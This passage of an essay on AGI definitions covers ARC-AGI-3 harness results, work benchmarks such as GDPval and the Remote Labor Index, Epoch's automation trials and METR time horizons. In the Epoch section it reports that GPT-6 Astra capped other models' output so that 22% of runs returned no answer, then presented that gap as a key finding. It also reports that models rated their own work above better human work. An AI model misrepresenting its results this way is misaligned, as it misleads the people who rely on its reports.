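The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it reached 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so if each cell takes one character, the record holds only about 42 pictures.

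OpenAI then ran the public games with two settings it already used in its own products. The first kept the reasoning from one turn to the next. The second, called compaction, summarised a long record where the official harness would have deleted part of it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted a better score and ran these tests itself, but its explanation led to a prediction that other people could check.

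ARC Prize checked it on GPT-6 Astra, running the model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The standard harness let Astra carry forward whatever notes it chose to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, came from OpenAI and used both settings from the July experiment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs (here rounded to the nearest $100):

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
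|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

In the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score by 24 points. In the adapter, more reasoning made almost no difference, because the model keeps its earlier conclusions and doesn't have to think as hard at each move. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none.

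The adapter was also cheaper, but the 99.9% run still cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the semi-private set.

In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Sol 7.8%, according to Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra's improvement over Sol was very large, but many reports misleadingly compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored in a different harness.

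Astra also used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that the notation Astra invented recorded each game as a compact set of logical rules. Marcus, who has long campaigned for AI that builds explicit models of the world, felt vindicated by this but wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was.

### The results of December 2026

The gap between harnesses has persisted in newer models. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these scores on ARC-AGI-3:

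| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best result in the standard harness, 81.2%, so GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead only when it keeps its reasoning. The standard harness partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, and Fable may be better at that.

On December 4, the foundation also announced the winners of its annual competition, in which entries must run offline on limited hardware. Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, compared with a winning score of 24% a year earlier. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize had promised to continue the contest until an efficient open-source system reached 85%. Four teams have passed that mark, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports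 that the first Grand Prize went to Chen. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but the $700,000 Grand Prize for that test remains unclaimed.

### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize has said that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI", in a statement quoted by Digital Matters. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the foundation's president, Gregory Kamradt, presents the test's games as a way to show that AI still falls short of human intelligence. By the foundation's definition, a system that can't learn the games as efficiently as people do isn't AGI, but a system that masters them might still be unable to learn other things. The test could therefore firmly rule out every model when they all scored below 1%. Several models now score close to 100% in at least one harness, so the test can no longer rule them out, and it was never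 designed to show that a system is AGI.

This position is reasonable because the definition covers any skill a human can acquire, while the benchmark covers short, silent puzzle games with clear rules and a definite way to win. Learning to calm an angry customer has none of these features. Marcus suspects that models like Astra do best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in ARC-AGI-3.

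ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out part of Chollet's measure: the experience a player had before first seeing a game. It counts only the actions taken from that moment on. If a developer had trained one model on a million home-made puzzle games and another on none, both could score 99%, and in Chollet's terms the second would be far more intelligent. The foundation tries to discount scores from such preparation, but it can't inspect a commercial model's training data. It deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which helps.

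People also bring prior experience to the games, including a childhood of handling objects and perhaps years of playing video games, which complicates the comparison with models. Chollet addressed this by limiting the tests to knowledge that nearly all people have. The comparison is still difficult because we often don't know a model's past experience, though we roughly know a person's.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure what it calls the "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. It has always aimed to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, so critics can't fairly call it cheating to release a new test after each success. But most people rarely have an idea that is new to the world. Unless ordinary people can do the new tasks, failing them won't show that a system falls short of human-level learning.

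### Is it the model or the system?

Astra's weights were the same in both harnesses. If AGI is a property of the model alone, it's unclear which score to attribute to Astra, since even the standard harness is software outside the model. If AGI is a property of the model and harness together, the two runs tested different systems, and both scores are correct.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, and they point out that the human brain also consists of connected systems with different functions. When we measure a person's intelligence, we test those systems together, including memory.

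Besides the calculator objection, they raise a problem with memory tests. If a tester wants to know what a system remembers about historical events and the system looks them up online, the test measures the system's ability to search. Giving people the same tools makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show whether a result came from the tool or its user.

On ARC-AGI-3, the Provider Adapter did none of the puzzle-solving for Astra, because it only kept Astra's own reasoning. A calculator, by contrast, does the arithmetic for its user. Testing Astra without the adapter is like testing a student on a long calculation while an examiner takes away the working after every line and leaves only a few short notes. We wouldn't treat the student's mark as a good measure of mathematical ability.

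Other harnesses do contain part of the solution. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around a few public games, then tested them on games the researchers hadn't seen. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness seems to have supplied a human strategy that happened to fit one game. The foundation believes a future AGI won't need "task-specific external handholding", and this result supports that view. The argument is much weaker against retained reasoning, which contains no hints about any game and is used in OpenAI's ordinary products.

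The standard harness is still better for comparing models, because it is the same for every model, but the adapter gives a better picture of what people would actually be using. GPT-12 would presumably be sold as a system, so anyone who claims it is AGI should specify which harness they mean.

### Continual learning

Goertzel and others argue that a model with fixed weights can't be AGI. Their argument is roughly that general intelligence includes getting better through experience, and such a model is the same after a million conversations as it was before the first. Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition already included this kind of learning.

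*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI, including continual learning, data efficiency and generalisation. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. For generalisation, that is hard to reconcile with the ARC-AGI-3 results, where the best score on unfamiliar games rose from 0.5% to 81% within a year, even in the standard harness. The claim is more plausible for continual learning, because a model can learn a game in an afternoon and retain none of it the next day.

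Developers could let the weights change during use, but a neural network that trains on new material can lose older abilities, because the same weights store both. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A model that learned from every user might also absorb mistakes or private information, and the version in use would no longer be the one its developer tested before release.

Changing a model's weights briefly is easier, and it has worked. In the 2024 ARC competition, an entry scored 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 using test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights while it takes the test. The 2025 winners used the same technique on ARC-AGI-2. But these adjustments are temporary and made for a particular test, and nobody has shown that a model could safely accumulate years of them.

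The main reply to Goertzel is that a system can learn without any change to its weights. It can keep recent experience in its context, the text the model reads before each step, and store the rest in files. Burnell and colleagues partly support this reply. They write that AI systems should be able to learn and retain new skills over time, but they want testers to measure only how well a system keeps track of information, regardless of how its memory works.

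The best recent evidence for the reply comes from *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026). Its ARC-AGI-3 agents ran on an open-source model, without internet access, on a single graphics processor. They tested ideas about a game with short series of actions, then saved three kinds of notes: rules they had confirmed, ideas they had ruled out, and scripts they could reuse. They could still read these files after the model's context filled up and was reset. The system scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, although nobody had trained the model's weights on the test games.

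A saved script can convert a supplier's invoices from euros, whereas with only a note that the supplier bills in euros, the model still has to do the conversion each time. An agent with a growing library of tested scripts is getting better at its job in a fairly full sense, even though the underlying model doesn't change. Another winning entry in the 2026 competition, by Alexis Fox and co-authors, gave a model a complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that history with code.

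Still, Frieder's run lasted nine hours, and people can finish most ARC games in a few minutes. The argument about continual learning concerns months and years. Notes may not work so well over that time, for several reasons:

- The agent has to know which notes are relevant before it has read them. This gets harder as the files grow.
- Summaries lose detail, and a summary of many earlier summaries can lose a great deal.
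- People can't put some skills into words or code. A sommelier's notes don't enable the reader to recognise a wine.

Astra scored 37 points less with the standard harness, which allowed it to write notes, than when it kept its full reasoning. So even within one game, the notes it chose to write were a poor substitute for the reasoning behind them. This shows that a system that takes notes can have anything from a weak memory to a nearly perfect one. It doesn't show that the weights have to change, because the adapter didn't change them either.

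A direct test would be to give a system a hundred related games over several months and see whether it learns the last ones faster than the first. People would probably improve with practice. If a system with fixed weights and good files improved just as much, Goertzel's argument would seem to show only that the learning wasn't happening where he expected. ARC-AGI-3 can't measure this improvement because it averages separate scores for separate games.

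### Which versions learn like a person

The fixed model could do very well on the ARC tests. The static puzzles are exam-style, and the games would need only a simple program to pass moves back and forth within a single conversation. But the model probably isn't AGI by ARC Prize's definition, because acquiring a skill normally includes retaining it. The model can work out a game or a supplier's billing habits as fast as a person, but it doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

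The project agent is the hardest to classify. If notes and scripts count as learning, it can acquire and keep most skills that people can write down. But the definition covers *any* skill, and the agent would struggle with those that depend on practice. A bookkeeper who has seen thousands of accounts may sense that one set looks wrong before being able to say why. The agent could keep that sense from one month to the next only if someone managed to write it down as a rule. On a strict reading of the definition, the agent falls short, though perhaps not by much.

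The learning agent can qualify on any reading, but continual learning alone isn't enough. An agent that needs 5,000 corrected invoices to learn what a new clerk picks up from five learns less efficiently than a person. Its robots also help it here, though they didn't on the cognitive tests, because a definition in which any human skill counts covers juggling and icing a cake, which no ARC test has ever included.

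## Doing most economically valuable work

Some definitions of AGI judge a system by the work it can do, as an employer might judge a worker. The best known is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't mention human-like thought or speed of learning, so a system can meet it regardless of how it does the work.

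OpenAI has since given the term less weight. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that deal more with the present and with who holds power. But the Charter's definition is still widely quoted, and it is more precise than "human-level" because we can at least list the work people are paid to do.

### Nilsson's employment test

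In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, similarly proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes his suggestion that researchers measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can perform. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) considers the employment test more demanding than asking a robot to earn a university degree.

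Nilsson clearly counted physical work, since the jobs listed in one of his lectures include housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. He also wrote of jobs, while OpenAI's Charter refers to work, which could mean separate tasks. On the other hand, Nilsson only required machines to do the jobs. A machine that did every job exactly as well as the average worker would pass his test but fail a literal reading of OpenAI's, because it wouldn't outperform the average worker.

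### The Charter's four conditions

Each phrase in the Charter's definition has a loose and a strict reading, and they give different verdicts on the three versions of GPT-12.

| Phrase | Loose reading | Verdict | Strict reading | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous" | Finishes an assigned project without help | The project agent and the learning agent pass | Holds a position for months and works out what needs doing | The learning agent might pass |
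| "Outperform humans" | Does better work than the median worker | All three could pass on short desk tasks | Does better work than skilled people who also use AI | None passes while people still improve the result |
| "Most" | More than half of the tasks on a list | The project agent could pass | A large majority of all working hours | Only the learning agent could pass |
| "Economically valuable work" | Paid work on a computer | The project agent could pass | All paid work, including physical work | Only the learning agent could pass |

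A fair standard for "highly autonomous" would be that the system needs no more supervision than a competent employee. A bookkeeper has a manager and a job description, and we still say she does the job, so a stricter standard would demand more of AI than we ask of people. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* expects people to keep setting direction, making trade-offs and taking responsibility as AI improves. The systems working under them could still be highly autonomous if people do this a few times a year, as a board of directors does, but they are closer to tools that people operate if people have to do it every hour.

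The phrase "outperform humans" does not specify what tools the humans may use. If GPT-12 writes better audit reports than 80% of auditors, an auditor who uses GPT-12 might still write better ones because she knows the client. GPT-12 would then outperform most auditors working alone, but not auditors working with GPT-12, as they would in practice. Requiring a system to outperform people who use it is probably too strict for most purposes, since no system would meet that standard until people had nothing left to add. But an employer would no longer want the auditor once GPT-12 met it.

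It is hard to judge whether a model can do "most" work, partly because evidence is missing for many occupations. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the US government's list of 923 occupations. Only 208 of these occupations have at least one task covered by five or more benchmark questions. These include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, so it has an interest in finding gaps. Still, any claim today that a model outperforms people at most work relies on guesses about hundreds of occupations.

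"Economically valuable" could mean whatever people currently earn money for, or whatever is worth paying an expensive AI to do. The benchmark GDPx uses the second meaning. Kan and colleagues think choosing tasks by share of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields with high returns. They therefore test chip design and quantitative trading but leave out government, real estate and insurance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first and adds that many tasks are already not worth the price of Claude Fable 5.2. Choosing tasks this way makes sense for tracking AI revenue, but it is a poor guide to whether a model meets the Charter's definition, which doesn't exclude government, real estate or insurance.

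### Whether physical work counts

"Work" includes physical work as well as desk work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) finds that robots can perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, "making up 34% of working hours". If the 34% covers all physical work, non-physical work takes up the other 66% of hours. If it covers only the part robots can do, physical work takes up about 45% of hours and non-physical work about 55%.

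A system without a body would have to reach "most" using the rest. To outperform people in half of all working hours, it would need to do so in

$$\frac{50}{66} \approx 76\% \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{50}{55} \approx 91\%$$

of the non-physical hours. So leaving out robots doesn't automatically rule out AGI by the Charter's definition, but it leaves little room for weaknesses in the desk work. And if "most" means 80% of all hours, a system without a body can't qualify at all.

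Anthropic also estimates that about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. A task can count as exposed even if a robot can do it only in a limited setting, so the estimate doesn't show that machines outperform people at most work. It also combines the abilities of many different machines. The Charter says "systems", in the plural, so a very loose reader could accept the whole collection as AGI. But that wouldn't make any single machine AGI, and GPT-12 would be one system.

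### Able to do the work, or actually doing it

Robots are cost-competitive with people for 0.3% of job tasks, according to Anthropic. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A definition of AGI based on what machines can do would therefore give a very different result from one based on the work employers have given them.

The Charter's wording favours ability. It uses "outperform" rather than "replace" and, unlike the profit test once included in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, doesn't mention profit. Judging by ability makes sense because a system can lose work for reasons unrelated to what it can do. If a country passed a law that only a human accountant could sign a company's accounts, GPT-12 would lose that work there without becoming any less capable, and it would be odd if it then counted as AGI in other countries but not in that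 one.

Cost is harder to set aside than law, because employers count it as part of performance. A robot that cleans a hotel room perfectly for $500 can do the task, but no hotel manager would say it outperforms a human cleaner. The simplest solution is to report the cost with the result and let readers judge.

Adoption is still useful evidence, even if the definition doesn't require it. Clients have a reason to check work they pay for, and a firm that still uses a system after a year has seen it handle cases that no tester thought of. Slow adoption might be due to habit or regulation, but it might also mean that a system is less capable than its test scores suggest.

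### GDPval and professional tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark for paid work, covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience provided tasks based on their own work, and OpenAI published 220 of these. Experts compare the AI's deliverable, such as a report or spreadsheet, with a professional's, without knowing which is which.

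In GDPval's first results, from autumn 2025, the best models were "approaching industry experts in deliverable quality". Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with work at least as good as the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. Those models are now well out of date. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, the model that started the September dispute, so we can't use the benchmark to judge how close Astra came to OpenAI's own definition of AGI. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

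A larger study covers more tasks in less depth. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 judgements from experienced workers on over 6,000 job tasks that language models can attempt in text. They found that AI ability mostly rises steadily in many areas rather than jumping suddenly in a few. If that continues, AI could come to do most desk work without any single release clearly being the first able to do it.

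### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. It was released in the same month as the GDPval paper, but AI performed far worse on it. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 freelance fields, which together took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. The median project takes a person about 11.5 hours and pays $200, according to Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety. The average project takes over 25 hours and pays over $580, so the set must include some very large projects.

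The automation rate is the share of projects on which human evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. In one project, the client wants a new version of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, delivered as a 3D model and realistic pictures. In another, the client wants a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a voice recording.

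Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the more recent results:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a best rate of 16.1% in July 2026. By either figure, the rate rose more than sixfold in nine months. Some of the rise is due to better harnesses, which gave the newer agents a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client might. The table includes none of the strongest models of December 2026, so the current best rate is probably higher.

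Even so, Fable 5 fell short on about five projects in six. Its ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone still looked amateurish. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen.

The testers gave Fable a budget of $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount each time, the average cost per successful project would have been about $950 ($150 divided by its 15.8% success rate), compared with $200 for the median human project. Fable stayed under the limit on most projects, so the actual average was lower, but that average excludes the cost of checking which results were good enough.

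The two benchmarks test different kinds of work, which probably explains much of the gap between their 2025 results. GDPval tasks mainly involve producing reports, slides and spreadsheets, while the freelance projects rely heavily on design, video and 3D software. A model could therefore be close to outperforming professionals in one part of the economy and far from it in another.

### Epoch's own work

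Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, checked its rankings by giving the models some of its own work. In November 2026, Hong reported that none of six leading models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two almost tie at the top of Epoch's index, where Fable has a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

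Epoch's first round, in October, had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received about as much background as a new employee would, and had its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 65%.

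*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) defines that percentage as the share of a task's requirements that the AI's work meets, using the same requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Epoch would be happy to hand over a task at 100%, but at 65% it would reject the work or send it back, so a model with that score hasn't done 65% of the job. It may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones.

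When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models in October, it set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, where a careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again. That month, Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart so crowded that readers would struggle to find the point, while Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

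In the November round, the models had similar trouble with judgement. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and were poor at picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious problem for any plan to have AI check AI. They did better at analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor.

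The failures resemble those on the Remote Labor Index. A commenter on the post by Hong and colleagues pointed out that 45.6% of the failures in the index's first results were due to work below a professional standard, and 35.7% to incomplete or malformed files. Better software skills could fix many of the bad files. Poor judgement of quality is harder to fix, because a worker who can't tell that a chart is cluttered has no reason to redraw it.

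No model met the standard on any task, but Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. We should expect a low pass rate when researchers remove the tasks that AI can do. Epoch is one small research group, and its tasks can't represent the whole economy. But they are real tasks, and the people who graded them know what good work at Epoch looks like. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained 17 points in about a month and OpenAI's gained none.

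### Finishing tasks and holding a job

In most of these tests, somebody has already done part of the job by defining the task. Scale AI chose freelance work because a project comes with a clear brief, a price and an agreed deliverable. An employee often has to work out the brief first. When the owner of a firm says that the accounts "feel wrong this quarter", the bookkeeper has to find out whether she is worried about cash, tax or a dishonest manager, because each worry calls for different work.

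Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect higher scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could take over an entire profession.

Self-contained tasks also leave out context that nobody has written down. The bookkeeper knows that one supplier always disputes late fees and that the sales director rounds up. Epoch gave its models a new employee's background for this reason, but an experienced employee knows much more, and has usually learned it by doing the job rather than reading about it.

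Some work also depends on dealing with other people. To close the quarter, for example, somebody has to get receipts from a colleague who ignores emails and persuade the owner to accept bad news. Anthropic found that the work exposed to neither robots nor language models is largely interpersonal or needs physical skills that today's robots lack. Similarly, Mollick leaves most jobs out of his own definition of AGI because using a computer is only one of the tasks they involve.

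Responsibility is the most doubtful item on the list. If a tax return is wrong, the firm can discipline its bookkeeper and the tax office can fine the firm, but neither can do much to GPT-12. This is partly a matter of law rather than ability. A court could allow an AI to sign tomorrow, as it allows a company to own land. But responsibility also involves skills, such as noticing one's own mistake, reporting it before anyone asks and refusing to sign something that looks wrong. Astra's pilot experiment failed on these skills, and changing the law wouldn't have helped.

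### Reorganising the work

The usual reply is that employers bundled tasks into jobs to suit people, who can do many different things but only one at a time, and can rebundle them to suit machines. Washing machines took over most of the washing without replicating a laundress's work with tubs, mangles and washing lines. A firm could likewise have one person talk to clients and settle disputes for fifty sets of accounts while AI agents do the rest of the work.

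This has begun on a small scale. Epoch now partly automates the chart-making step that it removed from its test, and its staff do the rest of the work. If enough employers automated parts of jobs this way, AI could be doing most of the paid work in the economy while failing every test of whether it could replace a particular employee.

I.e. the reply is right about economic effects, but it creates two problems for a definition of AGI.

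A machine can take over a great deal of work without being general if people arrange the work around it, as they did with the washing machine. The more an employer has to rearrange, the more the result reflects the employer's ingenuity. The people who remain may also be doing the part of the work that required autonomy.

If a report takes a person 60 minutes to write, and checking and correcting an AI's version takes 40, the firm saves only 20 minutes. Having AI do the checking too would save more time, but it isn't yet reliable. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. It was much too lenient on newer ones, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted 8.3%. To catch GPT-5.5's misleading bathroom picture, the judge would have had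 to open and inspect the 3D file, and operating such software is among the things today's agents do worst.

### Which versions could do most of the work

The fixed model isn't AGI by the Charter's definition. It may write a better tax memo than most accountants, but it can't open the ledger, send an invoice or do anything until someone writes to it. People who use it could become much more productive, and a firm might need fewer of them, but they would still be doing the work, with the model as a very good adviser.

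The project agent qualifies on the loose readings if its work is good enough. Running a project for weeks doesn't guarantee that, as the crowded chart and the faulty experiment show. The agent would have to outperform the typical professional at more than half of the paid work people do on computers, with about as much supervision as an employee needs. The standard is much higher if all working hours count. The agent would then have to outperform professionals in at least three-quarters of the non-physical hours, including much of the work of persuading, reassuring and managing people, and good notes alone wouldn't make it able to do that.

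The learning agent is the only version that could meet the strict readings of "most" and "economically valuable work". It can learn the unwritten context of a job by doing it, and it can work in warehouses and kitchens as well as offices. But the ability to operate robots doesn't show that it can outperform a roofer or a nurse, so its skill at physical work would need testing too. If it passed but its robots cost more than human workers, employers would keep the workers. It would still be AGI if the definition is read as requiring only ability.

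## Working alone for weeks or months

OpenAI's Charter requires AGI to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify how long a system must work by itself. A system is autonomous to the extent that it can achieve a goal without a person correcting it. A bookkeeping system that closes the quarter's accounts by itself is more autonomous than one that needs a clerk to fix its mistakes every afternoon, even if the finished accounts are identical.

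### Ability and permission

Autonomy in this sense differs from ability at single tasks, because a system can answer every accounting question correctly and still lose track of a three-week job. It also differs from permission, which is what people allow a system to do. If a firm requires a manager to approve every payment, its bookkeeping system will stop at each one whether or not it needs the manager's help.

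People can also give a system more permission than its ability justifies. Huxiu describes a small shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved leave requests without checking them, and lost $62,000 in four months.

Counting how often a system stops to consult someone is therefore a poor measure of autonomy. In an OpenAI demonstration that Huxiu also describes, two models had to build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking anything and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. A good employee would have asked too, because only the client knew the answer. The example shows that asking for information is different from needing correction, but because OpenAI chose it, it doesn't show how often Astra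 asks the right question.

### Two scales

Morris and colleagues, who wrote DeepMind's levels of AGI, put autonomy on a separate scale from performance. The bookkeeping examples here are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | A person does everything | A clerk adds up invoices by hand |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and hands over routine parts | Software reads the totals from scanned invoices |
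| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks | A chatbot drafts a tax memo |
| 3 | Collaborator | The person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals together | They prepare the budget between them |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person gives feedback or does small parts | The AI closes the quarter and a manager comments |
| 5 | Agent | The AI works fully autonomously | The AI runs the accounts department |

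("Expert" here describes a role, not a level of performance.)

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance because better performance makes more autonomy possible but not necessarily desirable. A chess program that beats every human can still serve as a training partner, which makes it a Collaborator on their autonomy scale. In their view, GPT-12 could be a superhuman AGI that everybody uses as a consultant.

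OpenAI's five stages of 2024 combine reasoning with the ability to act. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) lists them as conversational chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that can do the work of an entire organisation. A system that never takes actions can't get past the second stage, however well it reasons.

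The order of the stages has not held up very well. Astra's work on prime numbers surely counts as aiding invention, yet the freelance agents tested a few months earlier failed at most of their projects. Goldman also pointed out that AGI isn't on the list, so even if a model clearly reached the fourth stage, that would not settle whether it was AGI.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Neither scale comes with a test. The best-known attempt to put a number on independent work is the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

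1. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times. Software grades most of the work, and people check for cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
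4. The points where the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's two time horizons.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from ten hours to twenty.

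The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can run. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR wants tasks whose parts depend on each other, such as debugging a complex program in which each repair reveals a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up.

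The 50% success rate that defines a model's time horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From 50% to 99%

Huxiu reports that Astra completes 50% of tasks that take a person 12 hours and 80% of tasks that take 70 minutes. These figures probably belong to an older model, because METR's latest estimate for Astra is much higher. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. Huxiu's figures still show how much shorter tasks must be when the user needs higher reliability.

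At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure. Since 12 hours is 720 minutes, the curve has to satisfy

$$\left(\frac{720}{70}\right)^{\beta} = 4$$

which gives $\beta \approx 0.59$. The rest of the curve follows:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | about 20 seconds |

The data don't support reading the curve as far out as the last figure requires. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. For example, if the grading software wrongly rejects one correct answer in fifty, even a perfect model can't score 99%.

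The shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. The 90% and 95% figures in the table fall in this range, so they could easily be wrong by a large factor.

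If a model had the same risk of going wrong in every hour of work, a 50% chance of getting through 12 hours would imply an 80% chance of getting through almost four. The actual figure for 80% is only 70 minutes. The model probably fails some tasks because it lacks a particular skill, and it would fail them even if they were short.

### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks AI models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models presumably succeed at tasks of this length 50% of the time, which is METR's usual threshold.

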